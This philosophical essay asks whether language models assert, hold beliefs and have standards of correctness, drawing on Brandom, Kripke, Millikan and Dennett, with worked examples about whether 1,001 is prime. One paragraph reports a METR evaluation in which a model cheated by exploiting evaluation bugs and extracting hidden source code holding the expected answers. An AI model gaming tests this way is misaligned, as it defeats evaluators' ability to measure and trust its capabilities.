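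People who deny that machines participate in normative practices can still explain why the machines' outputs are so useful in them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes participating in norms from being used by people in a normative practice. A calculator can be indispensable to an accounts department without being an accountant. In the same way, a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" hasn't made a commitment that it is prepared to defend. People may still take the output as a claim because neural networks are so complex. Anyone can understand roughly how a thermometer works, but hardly anyone can follow how a network reached its answer, so the answer seems to come from somebody.

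According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), someone who interprets a message can keep score by attributing a commitment to the sender and assessing whether the sender is entitled to it. But scorekeeping requires taking part in a practice whose members assess and are accountable to one another. A system can produce a scorekeeper's words, for example by pointing out the conflict when a user says that 1,001 is prime and then that it equals 7 × 143. On this view, though, the system isn't keeping score unless it is also accountable for what it says.

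### The case for letting them in

Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also works from Brandom's theory but reaches a more generous conclusion. He argues that systems built on neural networks can be rational agents despite the networks' extreme complexity, and that any system able to give and ask for reasons has a place among those who reason. He seems right about complexity, since a teacher can ask a student to defend her answer and discuss it with her without knowing what her neurons are doing.

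The difficulty is saying what it takes to play the game of giving reasons. A chess program plays chess because the rules and the position on the board make its output a move, and an opponent who loses to it has really lost. If giving reasons worked the same way, a system that answered every challenge appropriately would be a player, whatever was going on inside it. But a claim about 1,001 is supposed to constrain what the speaker says next week, whereas a chess move doesn't bind anybody once the game is over.

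Brandom is more liberal than some philosophers who use his theory against machines. He doesn't restrict the practice of giving reasons to humans, and in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) he treats Turing's test as quite appropriate. His account of content also doesn't mention feelings. One can list what follows from "1,001 is prime", what supports it and what it excludes without describing what it is like to believe it.

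A common reason for excluding machines is that they aren't conscious. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness that animals have of their surroundings, from sapience, the ability to use concepts. Sambrotta cites Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), which proposes that something could be sapient without being sentient. Sambrotta answers that language models not only lack sentience but also can't hold the normative standing that participants need.

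However, it is hard to keep feeling out of that answer, as an earlier paper shows. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, denies that understanding a language requires any special subjective experience. He argues that a language user must be able to take responsibility, that this requires learning through reward and punishment, and that machines can't be responsible because they can't appreciate reward or punishment. But if understanding requires the ability to take responsibility, and that requires the ability to suffer, then understanding requires experience. He could say instead that a sanction only has to guide behaviour, but training does that too, so he would need a new reason to exclude machines.

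Some of the disagreement may come from people answering different questions. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that disputes about whether language models take part in linguistic practice conflate distinct dimensions of meaning and agency. One can accept that the sentence "1,001 is prime" has its usual consequences for anyone who reads it and still doubt that the system that produced it is answerable for any of them.

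### Whether a gradient update is a sanction

Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that training already includes a normative practice of correction. They have in mind fine-tuning on human preferences, in which raters choose the better of two replies. For each choice, the program that trains the reward model tries to make this quantity small:

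loss = −ln σ(a − b)

Here a is the reward model's score for the reply the rater preferred, b is its score for the other reply, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, σ gives about 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. When developers then train the language model on these scores, they also penalize it for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback in this process as a form of normative "sanctioning" and think it grounds the correctness of what the model says.

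Suppose, though, that the raters are in a hurry and prefer a short "Yes" about 1,001 to a long reply that finds the factor 7. Nothing in the formula concerns divisibility, so training will make the wrong answer more likely. The raters have made a mistake, and any of them who did the multiplication would admit it. So the standard for calling a number prime can't come from the ratings, because the ratings can be wrong by that standard. Arai and Tsugawa hold a consensus theory of truth, on which truth depends on agreement among language users, so they could reply that the relevant community extends beyond the raters and includes mathematicians. This is more plausible, but it bases the standard on human practice generally instead of the training process, and the dispute is about whether the model belongs to that practice.

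Arai and Tsugawa also reply to Brandom's attack on regularism. Drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they distinguish the views from inside and outside a practice. Insiders follow its norms, while an observer can describe the same practice as a set of dispositions. The norms and the regularities would then be the same thing under two descriptions. That may well be true of human practices, which plainly have insiders. It supports the case for language models only if the model itself is an insider, and not just its raters. Arai and Tsugawa don't claim to have shown this, and they leave open what would make a language model count as sapient.

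In his discussion of sanctions, Brandom imagines a community whose members must show a certain kind of leaf before entering a hut. They might beat anyone who enters without one, or they might bar the offender from a festival. The second penalty makes sense only for someone who already has permissions to lose. A gradient update, the small adjustment that training makes to a model's parameters, doesn't resemble either penalty very closely. An offender feels the blows and can connect them with the missing leaf, whereas the training program computes and applies a change, after which the model behaves differently. A teacher who gave students a pill that stopped them from calling 1,001 prime would change what they say without correcting them.

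The pill example exaggerates the contrast. Ordinary correction also works by changing a student's brain in ways she is not aware of. Training also doesn't have to remove wrong answers one at a time. After practice on enough numbers, a model may have a general way of finding factors, which is roughly what the teacher was hoping for. So working causally does not by itself disqualify an update as a correction. The better objection is that a low score gives no reason why "Yes" was wrong, and the model has no opportunity to dispute it.

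A user who types "7 × 143 = 1,001" does give the system a reason. No parameters change, but the system's next reply can depend on the multiplication. To test whether it does, suppose the system has correctly said that 1,009 is prime, and a user objects that 7 × 144 = 1,009. The product is 1,008, so the system should stand by its claim. A system that backs down whether or not the multiplication is correct is reacting to disagreement, while one that backs down only when it is correct is doing something much closer to what the student owed her friend.

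Ordinarily, though, the reasons and corrections a user gives in conversation are lost when the conversation ends. Training has lasting effects but gives no reasons. A student who learns from her mistake gets both the reasons and a lasting correction. Developers could combine these in AI systems, and to some extent they already do. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones, and developers can also train a model on conversations in which users corrected it. The objection therefore applies to how people currently build and run these systems, and doesn't show that no machine could be fully open to correction.

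### Withdrawing a claim and repeating it

Suppose that a system tells one user that 1,001 is prime, withdraws the claim when she shows it that 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, and then makes the same claim to the next user. Brandom compares the authority of claims to common law, in which a judge must justify any departure from earlier decisions to later judges, who may overturn her. Withdrawing a claim similarly changes what the speaker may say from then on. If the system goes on as before, it is unclear whether it has withdrawn anything.

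A student who gives up a claim on Monday may forget and make it again on Friday, but her friend can remind her and she can recognise the lapse as her own. A user could try to remind a system by pasting Monday's transcript into a new conversation, and the system would probably concede again. It would probably also concede if the transcript came from a different system or the user had invented it, because it would be responding to the multiplication in the transcript, regardless of who had made the claim.

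One could conclude that no commitment was ever made, so there was none to withdraw. Or one could say that the speaker existed only for the length of the conversation, although this leaves open who the lasting subject would be. The second view at least allows for real withdrawals, and it avoids an awkward result of treating the whole system as one speaker. If the system answers "Yes" three times in ten, it may be giving opposite answers to different people at the same moment, and a scorekeeper would have to record both. But a speaker that ends with the conversation no longer exists when the next user gets the same wrong answer, so if she wants someone to take responsibility for the repeated mistake, she has to turn to the company.

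Even within one conversation, it can be unclear whether a system has withdrawn a claim. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that regulation would be better than a ban, partly because AI companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to reconsider in harsher terms, including "commodification of intimacy". It described the worries as serious, compared them with those about social media and dating apps, and kept its conclusion. Finally, he told it to suppose that long-term studies had found increased social withdrawal and worse mental health. The model replied that such findings would conflict with what it had said and make a ban easier to defend, but it answered mostly in conditionals and never said that its claim about comfort was false.

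Muhammad concludes that the model described what a revision would involve without fully making one. This may be too harsh. The studies were hypothetical, and a careful person asked to suppose that they exist would also answer "in that case". She would have no new evidence, so she wouldn't have to withdraw anything yet. That reason would not apply to 7 × 143. Muhammad accepts that many people would hedge as the model did, but replies that people belong to a practice in which others can hold them to their words later. His case then rests on that reply, which three prompts in a single conversation can't test. A single exchange with one model is also weak evidence of how other systems, or even the same one, would usually respond.

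### Who asserts that 1,001 is prime

If the system doesn't assert that 1,001 is prime, we still have to explain what is happening when those words appear on a screen and someone takes them as an answer. The machine may be a proxy that speaks for someone else, as a recorded announcement speaks for a railway company. The mistake would then belong to whoever the machine speaks for. Sambrotta, who cites Nickel for this model, reports the objection that an ordinary chatbot has no clearly identifiable principal responsible for the content. Nobody at the developer has seen the reply or formed a view about whether 1,001 is prime. The proxy model fits OpenAI's mathematical results better, because OpenAI's staff publicly took responsibility for them. So whether a machine is a proxy may depend more on what people have agreed to take responsibility for than on how the machine works.

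Williams and Bayne think that assertion comes in degrees, and they place language models somewhere in the middle, near children just learning to speak. On their account, the reply would be a proto-assertion, and the mistake was perhaps partly the system's own. The article that Sambrotta defends rejects this because it holds that models respond to a different kind of norm, about which words go together, rather than partly grasping inferential norms. That objection depends on the article's claim about what training produces. A system that gave way to true multiplications and resisted false ones would be evidence against that claim.

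Sambrotta also mentions an account by Butlin and Viebahn, who emphasise whether an output has the function of describing how things are and whether its producer is open to sanctions. Sambrotta accepts that both are relevant but considers them insufficient without responsiveness to inferential norms. If gradient updates aren't sanctions, today's systems may not meet even the second condition.

According to Mallory, users engage in make-believe. They treat the output as if an agent had asserted it, much as people treat Italy as a boot when they say that a town is on its toe. Such pretence can convey real information, in this case where the town is. Sambrotta builds on this idea and calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts". They have the form of assertions, but no agent undertakes the commitments, so they fail somewhat as a wedding does when the person conducting it has no authority to marry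 anyone.

Make-believe explains how people can talk naturally to a chatbot without believing that anyone is there. It is a less convincing explanation of what a student does when she copies "1,001 is prime" from a chatbot into her homework, since she isn't pretending that the number is prime. She has made the claim herself, and when her teacher asks for her reasons, she will be responsible for discovering that 1,001 is divisible by 7.

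## Whether training gives a system standards of correctness

A heart that pumps too weakly is defective, even though a heart can't make commitments. Similarly, a trained system that can't make claims might still fail by a standard of its own when it answers that 1,001 is prime. But it is hard to say where such a standard would come from. Saul Kripke argued that it can't come from what a machine does or is disposed to do, because that includes its errors.

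### Kripke's argument about machines

Kripke sketched the argument in a footnote to *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and developed it in lectures in 1984. It grew out of a puzzle about people. Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both functions, so something other than those sums has to make 125 right and 5 wrong.

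The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with the view that a person means addition because she is disposed to give answers such as 125 for 68 + 57. First, some numbers are too large for any human brain to add, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Second, her dispositions include her mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and if her dispositions settled what she meant, she would mean some odd function for which 28 is correct. Third, a disposition concerns only what she will answer, not what she should answer if she means addition.

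Jared Warren tries to exclude mistakes by counting only the answers people give in normal situations, when nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with their thinking. An objection in the encyclopedia is that someone who meant a different function might also give the sum in those situations, and would then be answering wrongly. Trained systems raise a further problem, because a system that tries only 2, 3 and 5 may do so whenever it is running normally.

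According to *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016), Kripke's most important point about machines is that malfunctioning isn't a physical property. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to run. A number above 5 can be called "threefree" if it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A machine that labels 1,001 "prime" has malfunctioned if it is a test for primes, but it has worked properly if it is a test for threefree numbers. Asking what the machine would output if it were working properly doesn't settle which program it is supposed to run, because the answer depends on which program we assume.

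Real machines also have limited memory and eventually break. Kripke explained in his lecture that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of storage, can add but can't multiply. No physical device gives the right product for every pair of numbers, so anyone who calls a device a multiplier is comparing it with an ideal.

Several readers of Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) objected that an engineer can open the machine and see what it computes. She can learn a lot that way, for example that the machine never divides by 7. But another reader pointed out that every real computer runs out of bits at some point, so strictly speaking they all "quadd". She can tell from the wiring what will happen at that limit, but not whether the result is a failure to add or a success at quadding.

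David Lewis thought that some functions are objectively more natural than others, and that this makes addition a better candidate than quaddition for what someone means by "plus". Burgess finds this hard to believe. Even if Lewis is right about "plus", his view won't obviously help with 1,001, because "threefree" has no contrived exception built in and is arguably simpler than "prime".

McDowell rejects the puzzle because he thinks it depends on the mistaken assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before anything can accord with it. He may be right about people, but he takes for granted that they understand their words, and whether a trained system understands its words is in dispute.

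### Where a standard could come from

Kripke says that people overlook the problem because they usually talk about machines designed for a purpose. Suppose a programmer wants her program to check whether a number is divisible by any prime up to its square root, but she mistypes the limit and the program stops at 5. When it labels 1,001 "prime", it is wrong because of what she intended. A computer that fell from the sky would have no such standard. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* goes further and argues that an artefact must have an intended function, and that its liability to malfunction is a real property of the object, not just a feature of our concepts.

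Developers of a trained system write the training program and choose the data, but nobody specifies the answers, and perhaps nobody thinks about 1,001. Their intentions can still be relevant, because a general intention that the system answer questions truthfully covers numbers they never considered, just as the programmer's did. But if they intend truthful answers and then train the system only to please its users, their intention gives them a reason to be disappointed with a false answer but has had little influence on the system.

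The training objective shaped the system, but it may have little to do with primes. For a model trained only to predict text, a false answer that many people would write is a good one. Users can supply another standard, because they understand "prime" in its ordinary sense and can call "1,001 is prime" false. But that standard applies equally to the same words printed by a random process, so it doesn't show that the system failed at anything. The remaining candidate for a standard is a function that the system's internal states acquired because training favoured some of their effects.

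Judgements of the same behaviour can differ greatly depending on which of these standards is used. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

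METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The model did the same things under all three scoring rules. Stealing the answer is an efficient way to succeed if success means getting the expected output, but it is a failure if success means solving the task within the rules. Even then, "mistake" seems the wrong word for what the model did. METR had good reasons for its rule, but they came from the purpose of the test, which was to find out whether the model could do the work. We would need to know more about what the model's training favoured to tell whether it also failed by a standard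 of its own.

### Functions that come from selection

Philosophers who base standards on selection usually say, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so this account separates what something should do from what it is disposed to do.

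Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses this idea to answer Kripke. A male hoverfly catches a passing female by turning away from her and accelerating along a straight line that will cross her path. Biologists found that his turn follows a formula:

turn = a − v/10 ± 180

Here a is the angle of her image from the centre of his retina, in degrees, and v is the speed at which the image moves, in degrees per second. If the image is at 60 degrees and moves at 100 degrees per second, he should turn through 130 degrees. The fly has a mechanism that exists because turning this way brought his ancestors to females, and he presumably doesn't calculate the angle.

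A blind male hoverfly has no disposition to follow the formula, but Millikan holds that following it is still one of the fly's biological purposes. A healthy male that darts after a pebble follows the formula perfectly but fails at a further purpose, catching females. However reliably he chases pebbles, doing so is not one of his purposes, because it never helped his ancestors reproduce.

Millikan then invents a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same as the original except that the fly does nothing if the image moves at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in one direction. If no female ever produced such an image, both rules fit every successful chase in history. But she argues that the exception does not help explain those successes, just as a coat's red color does not help explain why its fur lining keeps the owner warm.

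Feser reports Jeff Buechner's objection that for any program evolution might have given us, there is another with the same survival value. Millikan has a good answer if the alternative only adds an exception that makes no difference. She admits that her answer assumes a real difference between natural and artificially constructed properties, so she needs something like Lewis's view after all. The purposes in her theory also depend on history, which nobody can find by looking inside the fly. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, she and Kripke agree that something external makes us mean plus instead of quus.

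Evolution did not select anything for answering questions about 1,001, so a trained system's function would have to come from learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes several ways to extend the account. Fred Dretske held that internal states can acquire functions when conditioning recruits them for a job. Justin Garson argues that things can count as selected because they last longer than others, even if they don't copy themselves.

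Millikan shows how learning can create a purpose that no ancestor had. Rats that fall ill after eating something avoid its taste from then on. If a rat eats soap and falls ill, it acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before. It acquires this purpose even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness, because the function of its inborn mechanism is to make it avoid whatever it ate before falling ill.

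Training a neural network resembles this kind of learning more than it resembles evolution. The training program repeatedly adjusts one network rather than breeding from a population of rivals, and a process inside the network grows stronger if strengthening it raises the reward. It seems reasonable to say that such a process is there because of what it did. But when the reward comes from people's choices, as with human ratings, the resulting function may depend on human purposes, as a calculator's does. The system would still have a standard of correctness, but one that depends on human minds.

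It can also be unclear which function training has produced. Suppose developers reward a system for correctly sorting the numbers from 6 to 48 into primes and non-primes. In this range, the primes are exactly the threefree numbers, those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A process that checks only those three divisors earns every reward, and one could say that training selected it for detecting primes or for detecting threefree numbers. The process would label 1,001 prime, although it equals 7 × 11 × 13. This is a failure if its function is to detect primes, but not if its function is to detect threefree numbers. Millikan's point about the coat doesn't settle which function it has, because neither description contains an idle exception.

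The developers checked the answers against a list of primes, but a list of threefree numbers would have been the same for these numbers. Using the list to argue for "prime" therefore appeals to the developers' aims again. Adding 49 and 1,001 to the training questions would separate the two functions, but other shortcuts would still fit any finite set of questions.

PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* says the main objection to these theories is that they fail to give states a determinate function. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to answer this objection since Jerry Fodor raised it in 1990. A common example is a frog that snaps at small dark objects, most of which are flies. Its visual state might have the function of detecting flies, food or just small dark things.

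### When internal states count as beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues apply the idea of function to language models through an account of belief. They think it is too quick to argue that models have beliefs because they know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and anyone who knows something believes it. They object that people can learn from things that carry information but know nothing, such as a dictionary or tracks in the snow that show which animals passed by.

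They grant, for the sake of argument, that some of a model's internal states represent the world. This isn't enough for belief, because imagining also represents things. A man who falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has a defective belief, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen, but imagining the same thing wouldn't be defective just because it's false. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, meaning that a belief must be true to avoid being defective.

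The internal states of a purely pre-trained model, by contrast, are only supposed to help predict text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that none of these states are beliefs and that such a model is generally arational.

On this account, a model could acquire beliefs in three ways. Developers can fine-tune it on human ratings that reward truthfulness, so that its internal states gain the function of being true. They can connect it to the world through perception, for example with a camera whose images affect its states much as sight affects ours. Or they can choose the training text for its truth. Text that just happens to be true wouldn't be enough, because the argument concerns what the states are for, so truth has to be part of the purpose of the training.

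Coherence norms then follow, because a belief and its negation can't both be true, so a model with both has at least one defective belief. A model that is only supposed to reproduce contradictory text has no such reason to be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues therefore hold that some language models are arational and that others are subject to the same coherence norms as people.

The weakest point in this argument may be the contrast between truth as a goal and truth as a means. Hofweber and colleagues say that a true internal picture of the world doesn't count as belief if its function is to help with prediction. But if human belief also owes its function to selection, that function was to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, and truth was useful for that. Millikan says a hoverfly can have the purpose of making a certain turn as a means to catching a female. On her approach, some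 states in a pre-trained model could likewise have truth as a purpose if they improved its predictions by being true. Anyone who rejects this for the model needs to explain why truth is more than a means for us.

### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

People can believe things more or less strongly. Philosophers represent the strength of a belief as a credence, a number from 0 to 1. A language model's probabilities aren't yet credences, because they concern which token comes next and not whether a claim is true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model, "Is it the case that p?" Their definition is:

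cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and ds(p) is the total probability of all replies that dissent. Suppose a model is asked whether 1,009 is prime, and the probability is 0.48 for replies that assent, 0.12 for replies that dissent, and 0.40 for other replies, such as "I can't answer that." Its credence that 1,009 is prime is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8. The probability of assent alone, 0.48, would be too low, since the model is four times as likely to assent as to dissent.

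They leave out replies such as "I am quite sure that p" because these assent to p but also comment on the model's confidence, and whether that comment matches its credence should be a separate question. They also don't require the model to assent to "not p" exactly as often as it dissents from p. A rational believer should do so, but requiring this by definition would make some kinds of incoherence impossible.

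The definition can give a misleadingly precise number if the model rarely gives a direct answer. If it assents with probability 0.016, dissents with probability 0.004 and otherwise does something else, its credence is again 0.8, although this rests on only a fiftieth of its replies. If a model normally writes a chain of thought first, counting only immediate answers would measure something like its first guess, while counting final answers would include any effect of the steps in between. The definition is meant to cover only beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it wouldn't work for a model that can lie by asserting the opposite of what it believes.

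### Why incoherent credences are a defect

If a model has credences and aims at truth, Hofweber and colleagues think that its credences ought to obey the laws of probability. They rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. It uses the Brier score, which for a claim and its negation is:

score = (t(p) − cr(p))² + (t(not-p) − cr(not-p))²

Here t is 1 for whichever of the two is true and 0 for the other. A lower score is better because it means the credences are closer to the truth. Suppose p is the claim that it rained in Lisbon yesterday, and a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. These add up to 1.3, although they should add up to 1. If it did rain, the score is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. Subtracting 0.15 from each credence gives 0.55 and 0.45, which lowers the score whether or not it rained.

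| Credences in p and not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

So the model could have improved its score without knowing anything about the weather. Joyce proved that this is possible for every set of credences that violates the laws of probability. If credences obey those laws, no change improves the score whatever happens. For example, changing 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.7 and 0.3 improves the score to 0.18 if it rained but worsens it to 0.98 if it didn't.

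The result depends on how we measure accuracy. Adding up the plain distances from the truth instead of their squares would give both pairs in the table a score of 0.9 if p is true and 1.1 if it is false, so there would be no reason for the model to change. Supporters of the argument therefore have to defend the Brier score or a similar measure.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model with a credence of 0.99 that Lisbon is in Spain and 0.01 that it isn't is coherent, but its score is about 1.96, far worse than anything in the table. In mathematics, coherence can be too strict a standard. The definition of a prime implies that 1,001 isn't one. If we consider only possibilities in which arithmetic holds, anyone with a credence above 0 that 1,001 is prime is incoherent, including a careful student who hasn't finished checking.

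### Changing beliefs because of evidence

Joyce's argument concerns the credences someone has at one time, while other norms concern how to change them. According to Bayesians, rational people update their credences on new evidence by Bayes' theorem, which combines how likely a claim was beforehand with how well it predicts the evidence. Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms of this sort don't yet apply to language models, even those fine-tuned for truthfulness.

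Their main reason is that it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. People get evidence by observing the world or learning from others. A model trained on comic book pictures can process images, but it doesn't perceive anything, because the images don't connect it to the world in the right way. A camera might eventually give a model something like perception, but they think the idea needs more work.

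Developers can change what a model believes by training it further or editing its parameters directly. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as something that happens to the model, not as its own response to reasons. The model's beliefs would still have to be coherent, however it came to have them.

They say less about corrections that a user types during a conversation. Since they mention communication as a source of evidence for people, they need to explain why a user's message can't be evidence for a model. They could argue that the model can't distinguish a message that supports a conclusion from one that merely makes certain words more likely. That would be a reason for doubt, but the claim would need testing on particular systems.

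### False by the raters' standard, or irrational

Human ratings may not give a model the aim of truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, and that a camera likewise connects a model only to how things appear. They leave open what it takes for truth to become the standard.

Millikan's example of the rat offers one way to describe a rater's mistake. If raters wrongly think that 1,001 is prime and reward the system for saying so, the system may acquire the function of calling 1,001 prime, just as the rat acquires the function of avoiding harmless soap. The reply would then fulfil that narrow function but fail at a more general one of giving true answers. This description applies only if the system has the more general function. If raters reward anything that sounds plausible to them, the system's function may simply be to sound plausible, and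 the false reply fulfils that function.

Checking answers against a reliable list of primes would remove the raters' opinions from training, but the system might then acquire the function of giving true answers without that of reasoning well.

Even a clear failure of function isn't obviously irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of these theories usually regard functional norms as descriptive. A pineal gland that fails to secrete melatonin is malfunctioning, but no "ought" follows without a further premise. Similarly, the hoverfly that chases a pebble has gone wrong, but nobody would call it irrational.

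Hofweber and colleagues would answer that a hoverfly's reflex isn't a belief. But their account of how a representation becomes a belief relies heavily on its having the function of being true, and much simpler things have representations with that function. Suppose two gauges on the same boiler read 60 and 80 degrees. Their makers designed the readings to represent the temperature accurately, and at least one reading must be wrong, but the boiler doesn't have incoherent beliefs.

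So having the function of being true can't be enough to make a conflict between states irrational. The difference may be that a believer can notice the conflict and use evidence to resolve it, while the gauges keep giving conflicting readings until someone replaces one. If so, it is hard to see how coherence norms could already apply to models that aren't yet subject to any norm of responding to evidence.

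## Whether being interpretable as rational is enough

We can understand very little of what people do without asking what they believe, but asking what a boiler's gauges believe doesn't help us understand the boiler. According to interpretationism, this difference is what having a mind consists in. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), define it roughly as the view on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Whether a system has a mind then depends on what it does and what it would do if we asked it more questions, not on what training selected its states for or whether anyone holds it responsible.

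### Charity and error

Davidson's interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. To do this, she relies on the principle of charity, which is the assumption that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of him. Davidson thought she had no choice. Without a dictionary of the speaker's language, she can often tell which sentences he accepts, and when, but she cannot infer anything about what he means from this unless she makes the assumption.

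Charity also led Davidson to think that mistakes are possible only against a background of true beliefs. He asked whether ancient people who thought the earth was flat had a false belief about this earth, if they didn't know that it is a large, solid body that circles a star. The fewer true beliefs someone has about a thing, the less reason we have to say that their false ones are about it. Likewise, a system can be wrong about whether 1,001 is prime only if it gets enough else right about 1,001 and about primes.

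### Dennett's stance and his patterns

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People who play against a chess computer do this when they look for its best move instead of tracing its electrical currents. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

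This can make belief sound like a convenience for the person predicting. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett replied that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data one by one. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If the dots form alternating black and white squares except for nine stray ones, we can describe the squares briefly and give the position of each stray dot in 10 bits, for about 90 bits in all. By this test, the squares are a real pattern despite the nine stray dots, but they would not be if a random half of the dots were wrong.

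Dennett thought that beliefs are patterns in a person's behaviour, and that mistakes are some of the behaviour that doesn't fit the pattern. Two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person, each with its own exceptions, and Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which interpreter was right.

### What "it stopped checking too early" adds

Suppose someone asks a system whether each whole number from 2 to 1,000 is prime, and it says yes if the number is 2, 3 or 5 or isn't divisible by any of them. It will be wrong 100 times out of 999. Someone who knows only the error rate can say that any given answer has about a 10% chance of being wrong, but someone who has noticed that the system never tests divisors above 5 can identify all 100 wrong answers, including those for 49, 77 and 91. A one-sentence description of the system's method can therefore replace a list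 of its errors, which is the kind of saving Dennett had in mind.

But this saving doesn't require beliefs. "It outputs 'prime' when 2, 3 and 5 all fail" picks out the same hundred numbers. To say that the system stopped *too early* is to add that it was trying to find out whether the number was prime, and that 7 would have mattered to it. The addition is worth making only if it predicts something else. Its main rival is the statistical description, on which the system continues text as people tend to, and people in a hurry often write this. An interpreter could ask further questions to decide between them:

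| Further question | If it stopped checking too early | If it reproduces common text |
|---|---|---|
| What is a prime number? | A correct definition | Also a correct definition, since textbooks are full of them |
| Is 1,001 prime? (first in sloppy spelling, then in formal prose) | The same answer | Perhaps different answers, since careful writers make the mistake less often |
| Are these large numbers prime? (ones that hardly anyone has written about) | Wrong just where the smallest factor is 7 or more | Wrong in no such pattern |
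| 7 divides 1,001, so what about 1,003? | It keeps going past 7 and finds 17 | It may well make the same mistake again |

The definition doesn't help. Adding "Take your time" wouldn't help either, because a hasty thinker would then check further, and the text that usually follows such a request is also more careful. The most useful questions change either the wording or the number and keep the other the same. Even then, both descriptions could be true of a system that predicts text partly by checking divisors.

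### Recent arguments about language models

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models sometimes do things that are easier to explain with beliefs and intentions than without. Their main case is a model that introduces a new name for something. Millière and Buckner's example is a model that names parts of a picture it has just made out of typed characters. The name can't have inherited its reference from the training text, because the thing it names didn't exist when that text was written. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who puts some trust in interpretationism should become more confident that models have intentions.

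Cappelen and Dever give the most sweeping defence in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that most writers on the subject argue about one mental capacity at a time, whereas Cappelen and Dever defend nearly all of them together, leaving consciousness aside. They start from what anyone can observe. ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. If it attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and a user says that Gareth Evans wrote it, it admits the mistake and corrects itself. They then argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.

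Cappelen and Dever's view is close to interpretationism but distinct from it, because they treat behaviour as strong evidence of a mind rather than as what having a mind consists in. A sceptic will say that "it understands the question" already assumes the conclusion. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds, and would put the success rate well above 99%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with canned replies, fooled people only briefly, if at all. A vice-president who didn't know he was typing to a chatbot wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

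This record may show only that we are good at recognising people, since until recently almost everything that talked was a person. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't seem to rely on outward form, because we happily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with bodies very different from ours. But our willingness to see minds in unfamiliar things is weak evidence of how often we are right. Developers also train language models on human writing, so the models will produce many of the signs we rely on whether or not they have minds.

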